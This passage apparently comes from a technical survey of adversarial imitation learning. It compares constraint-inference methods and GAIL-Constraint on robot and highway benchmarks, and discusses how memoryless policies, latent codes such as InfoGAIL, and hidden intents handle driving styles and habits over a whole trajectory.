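*Constraint inference* is a family of methods that learn the prohibition separately from the rest of the behaviour. They assume that the task's reward is known and look for the rules that explain why the expert did not earn more of it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an expert who prefers trajectories with higher returns but does not always choose the best. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, a trajectory $\tau$ that avoids $C$ has the probability

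$$P(\tau \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z_C},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is its return, $\beta$ measures how consistently the expert picks high returns, and $Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{\beta r}$ over all permitted trajectories. Forbidden trajectories have probability 0. Ruling out a trajectory makes $Z_C$ smaller and so makes the remaining ones more probable. The algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that makes the demonstrations most probable.

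The straight route to the charger has a return of 0.951, and the route round the rug has a return of 0.932. If these are the only two routes and $\beta = 100$, the driver should go straight 87% of the time. Ten demonstrations that all go round the rug would then have a probability of about 1 in 670 million, compared with 1 if the rug is forbidden.

Suppose the example also includes a 16-step route through a far corner, with a return of 0.860. With the rug already forbidden, the driver should take this route less than 0.1% of the time. Forbidding the corner as well would raise the probability of the ten demonstrations by less than 1%, so there is little reason to do it. The method can therefore distinguish the rug from squares the driver had no reason to visit, which matching visit frequencies alone cannot do.

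The absence of visits to a region is stronger evidence of avoidance when there are more demonstrations and when a driver with no objection to the region would enter it more often. If such a driver would enter it in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 demonstrations contain no visit, but only a 0.6% chance that 100 contain none.

Constraint inference assumes that the stated reward is complete, which rules out the rival explanation that the driver likes the squares beside the rug. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) expect that if the expert is not very good at the task, their method would find constraints that make the expert's mistakes look optimal.

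Scobee and Sastry's algorithm considers states and actions one at a time and requires a model of how actions change the state. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, removed both limits by training a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ to output nearly 1 for permitted pairs and nearly 0 for forbidden ones. Training alternates between this network and a policy that maximises the known reward while keeping its total violation below a small limit. A penalty on low outputs pushes the network towards forbidding as little as possible.

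This kind of training treats rare violations very differently from GAIL. In the version described in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), the cost of a whole run is 1 minus the product of the network's outputs at every step, so one bad step is enough to give the run a high cost. If the output is 0.01 for the step on the rug and 1 for the other 49, the run's cost is 0.99. A multiplier on the cost also keeps rising for as long as the policy exceeds its budget. The drawback is that outputs slightly below 1 add up over a run. If the network outputs 0.99 on each of 50 harmless steps, the run has a cost of 0.39.

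### GAIL with the task reward added

Anwar and colleagues wanted to compare their method with GAIL. Plain GAIL does not use the task's reward, which would have put it at a disadvantage, so they built a variant called GAIL-Constraint. Its policy trains on

$$r(s,a) + \ln \zeta(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the task's own reward and $\zeta$ is GAIL's discriminator. The policy learns the task from $r$, and the discriminator only has to supply the rule.

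GAIL-Constraint therefore differs from plain GAIL, and the changes have opposite effects. The task reward can encourage the policy to enter the forbidden region. For example, a robot rewarded for arriving early has an incentive to cross the rug, which plain GAIL doesn't provide. But the penalty from $\ln \zeta$ is unlimited, so GAIL-Constraint can penalize a rare lapse far more than the 2016 algorithm can.

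Anwar and colleagues first tested whether a policy could learn the rule and follow it. In one task, a robot on a small track earns 3 points each time it drives onto a golden tile. The expert drives clockwise round the track, as the designers intended, but a robot trained on the points alone steps back and forth on one tile and earns more. The other two tasks used the HalfCheetah and Ant robots. Both move backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers rewarded distance in either direction and forbade the region more than 3 units behind the start.

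GAIL-Constraint and constraint inference both reached the expert's level on these tasks. A third method, which learned the constraint with an ordinary classifier, did much worse. So the form of the penalty matters, as well as the ability to tell the expert from the learner.

The researchers next transferred the rules learned from the Ant to two other robots, an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple "point" robot rewarded for circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. With the rule from constraint inference, both robots reached the expert's level. With the rule from GAIL-Constraint, they never entered the forbidden region but earned less reward than robots trained with no knowledge of the rule, whose runs ended as soon as they entered it. Anwar and colleagues conclude that GAIL-Constraint had forbidden too much.

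This fits what a discriminator learns, since it also penalises harmless places that the expert never visited. GAIL-Constraint trained the Ant to obey the rule but did not learn where the rule applied. During the Ant's training, the task reward and continual retraining limited the harm from these mistaken penalties. A new robot that has to move differently is exposed to all of them at once, and retraining can no longer correct them because the discriminator is frozen.

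### A benchmark with forbidden regions

Liu and colleagues built a larger set of tests from five simulated robots and a highway simulation based on recorded German traffic. They trained the experts on the true rules and kept only runs that obeyed them. They also chose the limits so that a robot trained without them would tend to break them for extra reward. Their versions of HalfCheetah and Ant, unlike the standard ones, include the robot's position in the observations given to the policy and discriminator.

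The table gives the share of test runs that broke the rule. "Maximum entropy" is the method of Anwar and colleagues, and "variational" is a method by Liu and colleagues that learns a range of plausible constraints instead of one.

| Task | Forbidden | GAIL-Constraint | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | position below −3 | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | position below −3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
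| Walker | position below −3 | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | position above 0.5 | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Biased Pendulum | position below −0.015 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Highway, speed | above 40 m/s | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | gap below 20 m | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

GAIL-Constraint had the fewest violations, or tied for the fewest, on every task except Biased Pendulum. However, a robot that does nothing also breaks few rules, so the reward matters too. The next table shows the average reward that policies collected without breaking the rule.

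| Task | GAIL-Constraint | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,478 | 3,025 | 3,806 |
| Ant | 7,214 | 8,546 | 13,670 |
| Walker | 28 | 127 | 93 |
| Swimmer | 578 | 64 | 191 |
| Biased Pendulum | 0.85 | 1.02 | 6.64 |
| Highway, speed | −19.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Highway, distance | −17.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

GAIL-Constraint's lack of violations on Walker means very little, because its reward was only 28 and the robot probably barely moved. A later method scored over 1,800 on a version of this task without any violations. On the highway, GAIL-Constraint's cars left the road much more often than the others, and Liu and colleagues conclude that adding the penalty directly to the reward can badly damage the driving. The HalfCheetah and Swimmer results are better evidence for GAIL-Constraint. On HalfCheetah it had no violations and earned 91% as much reward as the variational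 method, and on Swimmer it had both the fewest violations and the highest reward. Results varied a lot between training runs, though, and its violation rate on Swimmer had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

All four methods struggled on Biased Pendulum, the task on which GAIL-Constraint failed completely. A cart balances a pole and earns 0.1 per step at or to the right of the starting line. The reward rises to 1 as the cart moves left to −0.01, and the forbidden region begins beyond −0.015. The cart can earn the full reward only on a permitted strip 0.005 units wide. A network has to change its output sharply at −0.015, although the reward is highest on both sides.

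Liu and colleagues also tested demonstrations that contain mistakes. They made the HalfCheetah expert act at random some of the time, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of its runs broke the rule. All the methods then broke the rule more often, with GAIL-Constraint and the classifier among the worst affected.

The formula for the best discriminator suggests why. Suppose the driver spends 1% of the time on the rug by accident and the robot spends 2% there. The best output on the rug is then 0.33 instead of 0, and a step on the rug lowers the reward by 0.41 under $\ln D$ instead of by an unlimited amount. Under the $-\ln(1-D)$ of plain GAIL, it lowers the reward by 0.29. A few slips by the expert are enough to turn a prohibition into a mild preference. This is correct for copying the expert's visit frequencies, but not for recovering the rule the expert was trying to follow.

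In small grid worlds, where the researchers could draw the constraints on a map, most of the learned constraints were larger than the true ones. Three of the four methods still produced policies close to the expert's, but GAIL-Constraint did not.

### Later comparisons

Other groups have tested GAIL-Constraint against their own methods, with mixed results. Gaurav and colleagues studied *soft* constraints, which a policy must satisfy on average but may break in a particular run. They measured how far the learned constraint was from the true one and how far the policy's visits were from the expert's. In the CartPole tasks, the cart must leave a forbidden area and then balance the pole either on the right or in the middle.

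| | Grid A | Grid B | CartPole, right | CartPole, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in constraint, GAIL-Constraint | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Error in constraint, Gaurav and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Mismatch in visits, GAIL-Constraint | 1.76 | 1.29 | 1.80 | 7.23 |
| Mismatch in visits, Gaurav and colleagues | 0.36 | 1.26 | 1.63 | 3.04 |

On the second grid, GAIL-Constraint's error in the constraint was about six times the new method's, but its visits matched the expert's almost as closely. The researchers found that GAIL-Constraint put the constraint in the right place on every task except CartPole (middle), but spread it over too many states and actions. An imprecise constraint is good enough for imitation if the policy stays where the expert went, and the researchers conclude that GAIL-Constraint imitated the constrained expert correctly on most tasks, as they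 had expected.

The blur causes more trouble where it covers the expert's own behaviour. On recorded highway traffic, GAIL-Constraint and the method of Anwar and colleagues gave high constraint values to more of the situations that the human drivers had been in. At 40 metres per second, both required a gap of 160 to 180 metres to the car in front, compared with 125 to 150 metres for the new method. On recorded lane changes, GAIL-Constraint again forbade some of what the drivers did. Nobody knows the true rule in either case, but a rule that the demonstrators break is hard to defend as a description of their habits.

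Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, concluded, more critically, that inverse reinforcement learning is unsuitable for learning constraints. They argue that it does not distinguish forbidden places from places that the expert avoided because they give little reward. In their grid world, the robot lost 1 point per step, and in some versions it sometimes moved at random. GAIL-Constraint always earned the most reward and violated the constraints most, because it did not learn to take them into account.

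That explanation fits the transfer test by Anwar and colleagues better than it fits this grid world. A robot that treats every unvisited place as forbidden should be too cautious, but this one took the shortcuts that earned more reward. The learned penalty seems instead to have been too small compared with the task reward. On the simulated robots, Baert and colleagues found that GAIL-Constraint performed about as well as their method on Ant, but on Swimmer it earned more reward and broke more rules.

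The two groups used the same formula for GAIL-Constraint, but details such as the size of the network, the number of updates and the scale of the task reward can determine whether the penalty outweighs the reward gained by breaking the constraint. Like Anwar and colleagues, Baert and colleagues report violations as a share of steps, whereas Liu and colleagues report the share of runs that contain a violation. The robot that spends one step in 50 on the rug has a violation rate of 2% by the first measure and 100% by the second, so rates from papers that use different measures are not comparable.

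Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise to the movements of the five robots. Their method lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 70%, and looks for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. At 70% it broke the rule in fewer than 30% of runs on every robot task except Biased Pendulum, and it had fewer violations and higher reward than GAIL-Constraint and three other methods. Raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% on Walker reduced the violations but also the reward.

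With more demonstrations, the same confidence level allowed a looser constraint and a higher reward. Inference from absence should behave this way, because when there are few demonstrations, an unvisited region may be forbidden or may simply not have come up, and a cautious learner has to avoid it either way.

### Whether constraint inference needs its own method

Baert and colleagues argue that GAIL-Constraint fails because inverse reinforcement learning is the wrong method. If so, better tuning will not help. But Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) defend its use in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

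Constraint inference usually involves three nested problems. The innermost is to train a policy on the reward $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the learned cost of a violation and $\lambda$ is its multiplier. The next is to adjust $\lambda$ until the policy stays within its budget, and the outermost is to adjust $c$ to separate the expert from the policy. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this three-level structure as inherently complex.

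Hugessen and colleagues point out that the multiplier is redundant if the cost function is free to grow. Suppose that for every cost function $c$ the learner can represent, it can also represent $\lambda c$ for any $\lambda \ge 0$. Doubling the multiplier then has the same effect as doubling the cost, so the learner can leave out $\lambda$ and solve

$$\max_c \min_\pi \; J(\pi_E, r - c) - J(\pi, r - c),$$

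where $J(\pi, r-c)$ is the expected total of $r - c$ under policy $\pi$. They prove that this gives the same answer as the three-level problem. Under further conditions, including that rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, the problem is simply inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

GAIL-Constraint's penalty, $-\ln \zeta$, seems to meet the first condition. Multiplying it by $\lambda$ gives $-\ln \zeta^\lambda$, and $\zeta^\lambda$ is also between 0 and 1, so a flexible enough discriminator can represent it. The theorem does not cover GAIL-Constraint's training, because a discriminator learns by classifying pairs rather than maximising the difference above. But the theorem gives no reason to think that an adversarially learned penalty must fail to produce avoidance.

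The researchers report that their simplified method matched or outperformed earlier ones on a set of simulated control tasks. They also note that earlier papers included simple inverse reinforcement learning baselines without optimising them for this purpose, which is a reason for caution about GAIL-Constraint's poor results.

They propose several changes to make training more reliable:

- **Costs that are never negative.** The learned function can then discourage the policy from entering a place but can't pay it to go anywhere. To keep the cost near zero on the expert's states, the method penalises large values there and lets the cost grow elsewhere.
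- **Separate value estimates.** One network predicts the future task reward, which stays the same throughout training, and another predicts the future cost, which keeps changing.
- **Resetting the last layer.** The task reward is available from the start, while the cost takes time to learn, so the policy may settle early on behaviour that ignores the rule. Resetting the final layer of the network from time to time makes it easier to change course.

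The last of these problems affects only learners that have access to the task reward. A plain GAIL policy is trained without it, so there is no early period in which the policy learns to cross the rug to earn more of that reward.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even a successful method may not learn the rule the expert had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference finds the states from which breaking the rule is unavoidable, not just those where it has already been broken. Control engineers call this larger set a backward reachable tube.

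Suppose the robot needs two squares to brake. If it is one square from the rug and heading for it at full speed, it will end up on the rug whatever it does next. The driver never gets into this situation, because it would put the robot on the rug. The demonstrations are therefore the same whether the driver wants to avoid only the rug or also every situation that inevitably leads to it.

The proof uses a classifier that compares an unconstrained learner with the expert. At its best, this classifier gives each state the cost

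$$c(s) = \ln \frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

which is infinite wherever the learner goes and the expert never does. The sign aside, this is the reward $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ of a GAIL discriminator that sees only states. The result therefore also describes what an ideal discriminator of this kind would penalise at the start of training, when the learner still goes everywhere.

The theorem holds only if the expert visits every state from which the rule can still be kept. Otherwise, harmless states that the expert never reached are also given infinite cost. A single driver who takes the same route every day falls far short of this condition. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee and suggest combining demonstrations of many tasks that share the same rule.

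Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated small vehicle with a round obstacle in the middle of its space. They trained experts to drive between about 200 pairs of starting points and goals. One version of the vehicle was agile, able to turn and change speed quickly, and the other was sluggish. For each version, they computed the true set of hopeless states and compared it with the learned constraint. The constraint resembled the computed set in both cases. It was visibly larger for the sluggish vehicle, and for the agile one it nearly coincided with the obstacle. They suspect that earlier papers missed the difference between the constraint and the obstacle because those papers mostly tested agile systems.

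This matters when someone applies the learned constraint to another machine. A constraint learned from an agile vehicle also works for a sluggish one, since it marks little more than the obstacle and the new vehicle can learn its own braking distance. But a constraint learned from a sluggish vehicle makes an agile one too cautious, because it forbids approaches that the agile one could easily abort. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from several machines and keeping only the states that all of them forbid.

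The result also affects how to interpret a probe of the discriminator. If the output falls before the robot reaches the rug, the discriminator may be blurred, or the fall may correctly reflect that the robot can no longer stop. Varying the robot's speed at the same position would help to distinguish the two. A blurred discriminator's output would fall there at any speed, while the output of one that had learned about braking would fall only when the robot was moving towards the rug too fast to stop.

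### What follows for plain GAIL

All these comparisons give the learner the task's reward, so they are only indirect evidence about plain GAIL. GAIL-Constraint's success on HalfCheetah shows that a discriminator can teach a policy to keep out of a region despite an incentive to enter it. A plain GAIL policy lacks this incentive, but it also has to learn everything else from the discriminator. In addition, the original reward form allows only a small penalty for briefly entering the region.

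Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues tested plain GAIL around obstacles with a simulated car, and Qiao and colleagues did so with crowds, but neither study isolates a habit that doesn't affect the reward. Hitting an obstacle ended the car's run and so determined its score, and the pedestrians may have had few collisions only because many never got through the door.

Researchers could run a more direct test by training plain GAIL on the robots and demonstrations from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, without the task reward, and counting the runs that enter the forbidden region. HalfCheetah would be a poor choice. Its expert runs forwards because the way back is blocked, so an imitator that has learned only to run forwards will avoid the region without having learned anything about it.

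Biased Pendulum would be more revealing, because the expert has a strong incentive to stay next to the boundary. Suppose the expert keeps the cart in the middle of the permitted strip, at −0.0125, and the imitator has the same average position but varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.001. If this variation is normally distributed, the imitator is over the boundary on about 0.6% of its steps. If the variation is also independent from step to step, 46% of runs that last the maximum 100 steps would break the rule. The imitator would match the expert's position to within a fraction of the strip's width but still enter the forbidden region in many of its runs.

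## Order, habit and individual style across a whole trajectory

A robot that strays over a boundary spends time where the expert never goes, so its visit frequencies differ from the expert's. But some habits concern how one part of a run relates to another, and a learner can break these in most of its runs while matching every visit frequency exactly.

### Two forks in a row

Suppose a corridor splits around a pillar, rejoins at a single square, and splits again around a second pillar. On a floor plan, half the drivers pass both pillars on the upper side and half pass both on the lower side. The robot picks a side at random at each pillar.

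At each of the two pillars, the robot goes up in half its runs, as the drivers do, so it visits every square and takes every action exactly as often as they do. The best discriminator therefore outputs 0.5 everywhere, and the reward is the same for every step. But the robot goes up and then down in a quarter of its runs, and down and then up in another quarter, although no driver ever did either.

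A classifier that received whole routes could detect this. Given equal numbers of runs from the drivers and the robot, it would correctly label all of the drivers' runs and half of the robot's, or 75% overall. The table compares three robots, counting only the choices at the pillars.

| Robot's behaviour | Best $D$ for a single choice | Jensen-Shannon divergence, single choices | Jensen-Shannon divergence, whole routes |
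|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a side at random each time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Always goes up at both | 0.33 for up, 1 for down | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Half its runs up at both, half down at both | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

GAIL's objective gives a perfect score both to a robot that mixes the routes and to one that keeps to a single route on each run. Keeping to a route takes memory, because the square before the second pillar is the same whichever way the robot came. Each occupancy measure corresponds to only one memoryless policy, so a memoryless robot that matches the drivers' occupancy measure perfectly has to mix the routes.

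### Every policy has a memoryless double

The forks are an instance of a general theorem in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022). For any policy, even one whose actions depend on everything that has happened in a run, there is a *Markov* policy, which uses only the current state, with the same occupancy measure. The usual way to get a policy from an occupancy measure, dividing the frequency of each action by the total for its state, produces this Markov policy. The occupancy measures match because the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the expert's visit frequencies satisfy the same flow equation as a Markov policy's, however the expert chose the actions. The theorem holds whenever future visits are discounted, and often when they are not.

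Laroche and colleagues knew the result from unpublished lecture notes and believed nobody had formally proved it. But *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites versions of it for general state spaces, one from 1997.

A group of drivers also counts as a single policy with memory, one that picks a driver at the start of each run and keeps that driver to the end. So recordings from a hundred different drivers have the same visit frequencies as one memoryless driver, whose driving may not resemble that of any of the hundred.

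Timing can be lost in the same way. In an example adapted from Laroche and colleagues, the driver always waits at the window for exactly nine steps and leaves on the tenth. If we ignore discounting, the memoryless double has a one-in-ten chance of leaving at every step. Its average stay is the same, but it leaves on the first step in 10% of runs and waits exactly nine steps in only 4%.

Suppose the driver always visits the window, then the door, then the charger, where the run ends, and returns to a central square between errands. The driver leaves the centre once in each of three directions, so the imitator picks each direction with a probability of one third. It still averages one visit to the window and one to the door per run, but it follows the driver's order in only one run out of 27 and goes straight to the charger in a third of its runs.

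However, a discriminator that scores single steps can sometimes detect a fixed order. If the driver goes directly from the window along the wall to the door, the recordings contain steps towards the door and none the other way, so the discriminator can penalise a robot that runs the errands in reverse.

A policy and its memoryless double have the same average return, but the distribution of their returns can differ. Suppose going up at the first pillar and going down at the second each earn 1. Every driver then gets exactly 1, while the robot that mixes the routes gets 0 in a quarter of its runs and 2 in another quarter. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) constructs a three-step task in which no memoryless policy comes close to the expert's distribution of returns. The paper focuses on experts with a particular attitude to risk, such as investors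 and drivers.

### What memory repairs

If the state includes which way the robot went round the first pillar, the square before the second pillar becomes two states, and matching visit frequencies again guarantees matching routes. The policy and the discriminator both need this information. If only the policy has it, the robot can keep to the drivers' routes but earns no extra reward for doing so. If only the discriminator has it, the robot can't reproduce the drivers' mix of routes because it doesn't remember which way it went. Mixing the routes and always going up both give a whole-route divergence of 0.43, so the objective doesn't favour imitating all the drivers badly over imitating only half of them.

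The information to add depends on the habit. A clock lets the learner reproduce the nine-step wait at the window, but it doesn't help with the forks if both ways round the pillar take equally long. A list of places already visited lets the learner reproduce the order of the errands. For attitudes to risk, Lazzati and Metelli add the total reward so far, and prove that some policy with this information has exactly the expert's distribution of returns.

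Adding the entire history would cover every case, but it can require an impractical number of demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli prove that matching the distribution of returns in a strict sense can take exponentially more demonstrations as the task gets longer. With 11 states and ten steps, a learner that knows the environment and the reward can still get the probability of some set of returns wrong by 18 percentage points after nearly a billion demonstrations. Matching whole trajectories is at least as hard, since a trajectory determines its return, so in practice someone has to choose which parts of the history to include.

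A recurrent network carries forward a summary of what it has observed, and training determines what that summary keeps. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained such a policy on recorded traffic from a Los Angeles motorway. On most measures of dangerous driving, it came closer to the recordings than cloned policies did, though it braked hard less often than people do. Memory helps when the current view leaves something out, such as a hidden car. But if the discriminator scores only single steps, the reward doesn't directly encourage the policy to use its memory to reproduce the order in which a demonstrator habitually does things.

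### Losing a style during training

A robot that always goes up has a different problem, mode collapse, also called mode loss. The objective penalizes it for leaving out the other drivers, with a divergence of 0.43, and a single step down would receive a very large reward. If training still ends with this policy, the cause is the training process or the policy network.

One cause is a lack of exploration, as with a window that the robot never reaches. Another is the form of the policy, because many policies for continuous control draw each action from a bell curve around one value. Such a policy can't steer left and right equally often from the same spot without often steering into the pillar, so always steering to one side may be the best it can do.

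Fu, Tang and colleagues, in *Ess-Info GAIL* (2023), found mode loss on a simulated arm whose expert reached for six targets. The observations did not include the target. The arm trained with GAIL reached only a few of them, and some policies learned just one or two, so they scored lower on average across all six targets than a policy that moved at random.

Recording the whole route of each run makes it possible to distinguish the two problems. If the learner never takes one of the experts' routes, it has lost a mode. If it takes routes that no expert took, it may be mixing styles that the discriminator cannot separate.

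### InfoGAIL's hidden code

The best-known repair gives the policy a label for the style it should follow. In Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, the algorithm draws a *latent code* $c$ at the start of each run, for example 0 or 1, and the policy $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ receives it at every step. A third network, $Q$, tries to guess the code from the robot's behaviour. Training adds a bonus for making the guess easy:

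$$L_I = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(c \mid s,a)\big] + H(c),$$

where $H(c)$ is the entropy of the code. This is a lower bound on the *mutual information* between code and behaviour, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Without the bonus, the policy could ignore the code. The demonstrations need no labels, but the researcher has to choose the number of codes and how often each one comes up.

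Probably the clearest published case of the problem with the two forks is a test by Li and colleagues in a racing simulator with camera images. A person gave 80 demonstrations of overtaking another car, some on the left and some on the right. Ordinary GAIL overtook on the right, then swung suddenly to the left. The researchers attribute this to the discriminator, which judges single steps, so the car could produce many of the steps that belong to overtaking on the left without ever doing so.

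InfoGAIL's policy overtook on the left with one code and on the right with the other, with few exceptions. The network $Q$ assigned 82% of the human driver's steps to the correct side. Guessing would get 50%, and the best classifier trained with labels got 91%.

The paper also reports that InfoGAIL's car drove further without a crash than GAIL's, 1,227 against 914, and slightly further than the human driver. This is not evidence about styles, because those runs did not use the latent code. The improvement came from other changes, including a bonus for speed.

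A code that stays fixed for the whole run acts as memory and lets the robot keep to the drivers' routes at the two pillars. But InfoGAIL's objective does not require it to. Suppose code 0 means up and then down, and code 1 means down and then up. Each choice still occurs half the time, so the discriminator outputs 0.5. The code can still be inferred from every choice, so the bonus is at its maximum. The invented routes therefore get the same score as the real ones. The overtaking task is easier because a car that starts to pass on the left is still on the left a moment later, so its position at each step depends on its earlier choice.

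### Styles of unequal frequency

InfoGAIL normally draws every code equally often. If there are two codes, and 90% of drivers take the upper route while 10% take the lower one, a code reserved for the lower route would be drawn in half the runs, and the discriminator would penalise the excess. To match the demonstrations, that code has to produce the upper route in 80% of its runs, so it no longer represents a single style.

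Ess-InfoGAIL, the method of Fu and colleagues, learns how often to draw each code and also uses a style label on 0.5% to 2% of the data. It groups the remaining demonstrations so that most of them clearly belong to one style. The researchers measured how well the codes matched the actual behaviours on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Arm, six targets | Pushing, six goals | Humanoid, three behaviours |
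|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAIL | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Learned frequencies, no labels | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Labels, but no learned frequencies | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Fu and colleagues designed the method for unequal data, but the labels seem to account for most of its improvement over InfoGAIL. Learning the frequencies without labels hardly improved on InfoGAIL. InfoGAIL's score on the arm also changed little with the imbalance, from 0.33 when the most common target had 20 times as many examples as the rarest to 0.29 when it had 200 times as many. Fu and colleagues did not test equal numbers of examples, so InfoGAIL may do poorly on this task even then. The method needs few labels. For the arm, 0.5% of the data is about ten short runs per target.

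### Continuing as a particular driver

A random code doesn't work when the policy has to take over from a specific person. If a cautious driver hands over control, the car should keep driving cautiously. *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning* (Kuefler and Kochenderfer, 2018) infers the code from the last five seconds before the handover. The network $Q$ predicts a code for each of the 50 steps in that period, and the policy uses the most frequent prediction from then on.

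The demonstrations came from four kinds of simulated driver on an oval track. Aggressive drivers went fast and kept short gaps, passive ones went slowly and kept long gaps, "speeders" combined high speed with long gaps, and "tailgaters" combined low speed with short gaps. Because $Q$ now both selects and predicts the code, it can make prediction trivial by assigning every driver the same one. This happened until the researchers added a bonus for using all the codes.

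On new drivers, agreement between inferred codes and true styles was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. InfoGAIL reached 0.16, and a classifier trained with labels reached 0.95. Most of the information about style was therefore in the data, but the unsupervised methods did not find it.

Over 30-second drives, the new method stayed closest to the original driver's speed and position. GAIL kept to the driver's style for about ten seconds, then drifted towards an average. Kuefler and Kochenderfer attribute this to adversarial training's tendency to favour only some of the modes in the data. But a memoryless policy would drift even if it matched the data perfectly. A car's current speed reveals much of its driver's style, so the policy can continue that style until slow traffic brings every car to the same speed and removes the information.

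The method clearly reproduced a driver's individual speed better than the habit, shared by all the drivers, of staying on the road. The simulated experts almost never crashed or left the road, but the method's cars spent 7% of the time off the road and 6% in collisions, compared with 17% and 6% for GAIL. The test continued after an accident, so one mistake could add many bad steps to these figures.

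### Giving each demonstration one code

*Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from cloning instead. For each demonstration, the algorithm tries several codes, keeps the one with which the policy best predicts the actions in the entire trajectory, and then trains the policy on that trajectory with that code. A demonstration that goes up twice therefore has one code, and cloning teaches the policy to go up both times under it, whereas InfoGAIL can mix up the two choices. A second version adds GAIL's objective to the cloning loss.

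The researchers compared both versions with InfoGAIL and with VAE-GAIL, which compresses each demonstration into a list of numbers and gives that list to the policy and the discriminator. Each style had its own reward, such as speed in one of six directions, so a policy that used the same style for every code would score badly. The table shows the average reward on five of the seven tasks.

| Task | Expert | Cloning with codes | With GAIL added | InfoGAIL | VAE-GAIL |
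|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three circles | 998 | 992 | 986 | 766 | 912 |
| Ant, six directions | 1,032 | 1,073 | 1,023 | −15 | −573 |
| HalfCheetah, forwards or backwards | 1,686 | 222 | 1,533 | 484 | 84 |
| Humanoid, six directions | 6,207 | 5,996 | 5,458 | 1,334 | 2,286 |
| Hopper, six speeds | 2,230 | 2,222 | 2,015 | 1,217 | 1,066 |

Vahabpour and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods fail to imitate individual styles. They also measured the spread of end points for a reaching arm and found that InfoGAIL's covered a volume about a seventh the size of the expert's, which is mode loss on a continuous range of targets.

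The comparison may somewhat understate what InfoGAIL can do. Li and colleagues had shown that it could cleanly separate three circles in nearly the same task. Vahabpour and colleagues first trained InfoGAIL's policy by cloning with random codes, which teaches the policy to ignore the code, and adversarial training then had to undo this. They started their own method with informative codes instead.

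Adding GAIL to cloning lowered the score on six of the seven tasks but raised it greatly on HalfCheetah. Cloning supplied the styles, and GAIL mainly helped the agent recover when something unexpected happened. When the researchers changed the ant's code mid-run so that it had to turn, the purely cloned ant often toppled over, while the version with GAIL managed all six directions. When 20% of actions were replaced by random ones, performance on several tasks also improved with less weight on cloning.

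### Intentions that change during a run

A code that stays fixed for the whole trajectory cannot represent someone who finishes one task and starts another. *IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) treats the current task as a hidden *intent* that can change at any step. The paper points out that models with different intents can have the same occupancy measure over states and actions, so matching that measure may give a model far from the expert. The method alternates between estimating the intents behind each demonstration and training both the policy and the switching between intents to match an occupancy measure that includes the intent, without using a discriminator.

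In one task, an agent has to visit between two and five landmarks in any order. It observes its position but not which landmarks it has already visited. It earns 10 points for each new landmark and loses 0.1 for each step.

| Landmarks | Expert | Cloning | Option-GAIL | IDIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.2 | −8.7 | −10.5 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 22.3 | −7.1 | −11.3 | 20.6 |
| 5 | 40.1 | −6.3 | −12.9 | 27.9 |

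Option-GAIL, an adversarial method, also models hidden intents that change over time, but this memory alone was not enough. With three landmarks, it identified the current one only 44% of the time, even when given the true intents for 20% of the demonstrations. Guessing gives 33%, and IDIL reached 93%. Seo and Unhelkar consider adversarial training unstable, but they did not test a version of IDIL with a discriminator, so the cause of the gap between the two methods remains unknown.

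With five landmarks, IDIL still outperformed the other methods by a wide margin, but it fell further behind the expert. Its next intent depends only on the position and the previous intent, which don't hold enough information to keep track of four earlier visits. The task also accepts any order, so it tests whether an agent remembers what it has done, but not whether it copies a demonstrator who always starts with the same landmark.

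### Judging more than one step

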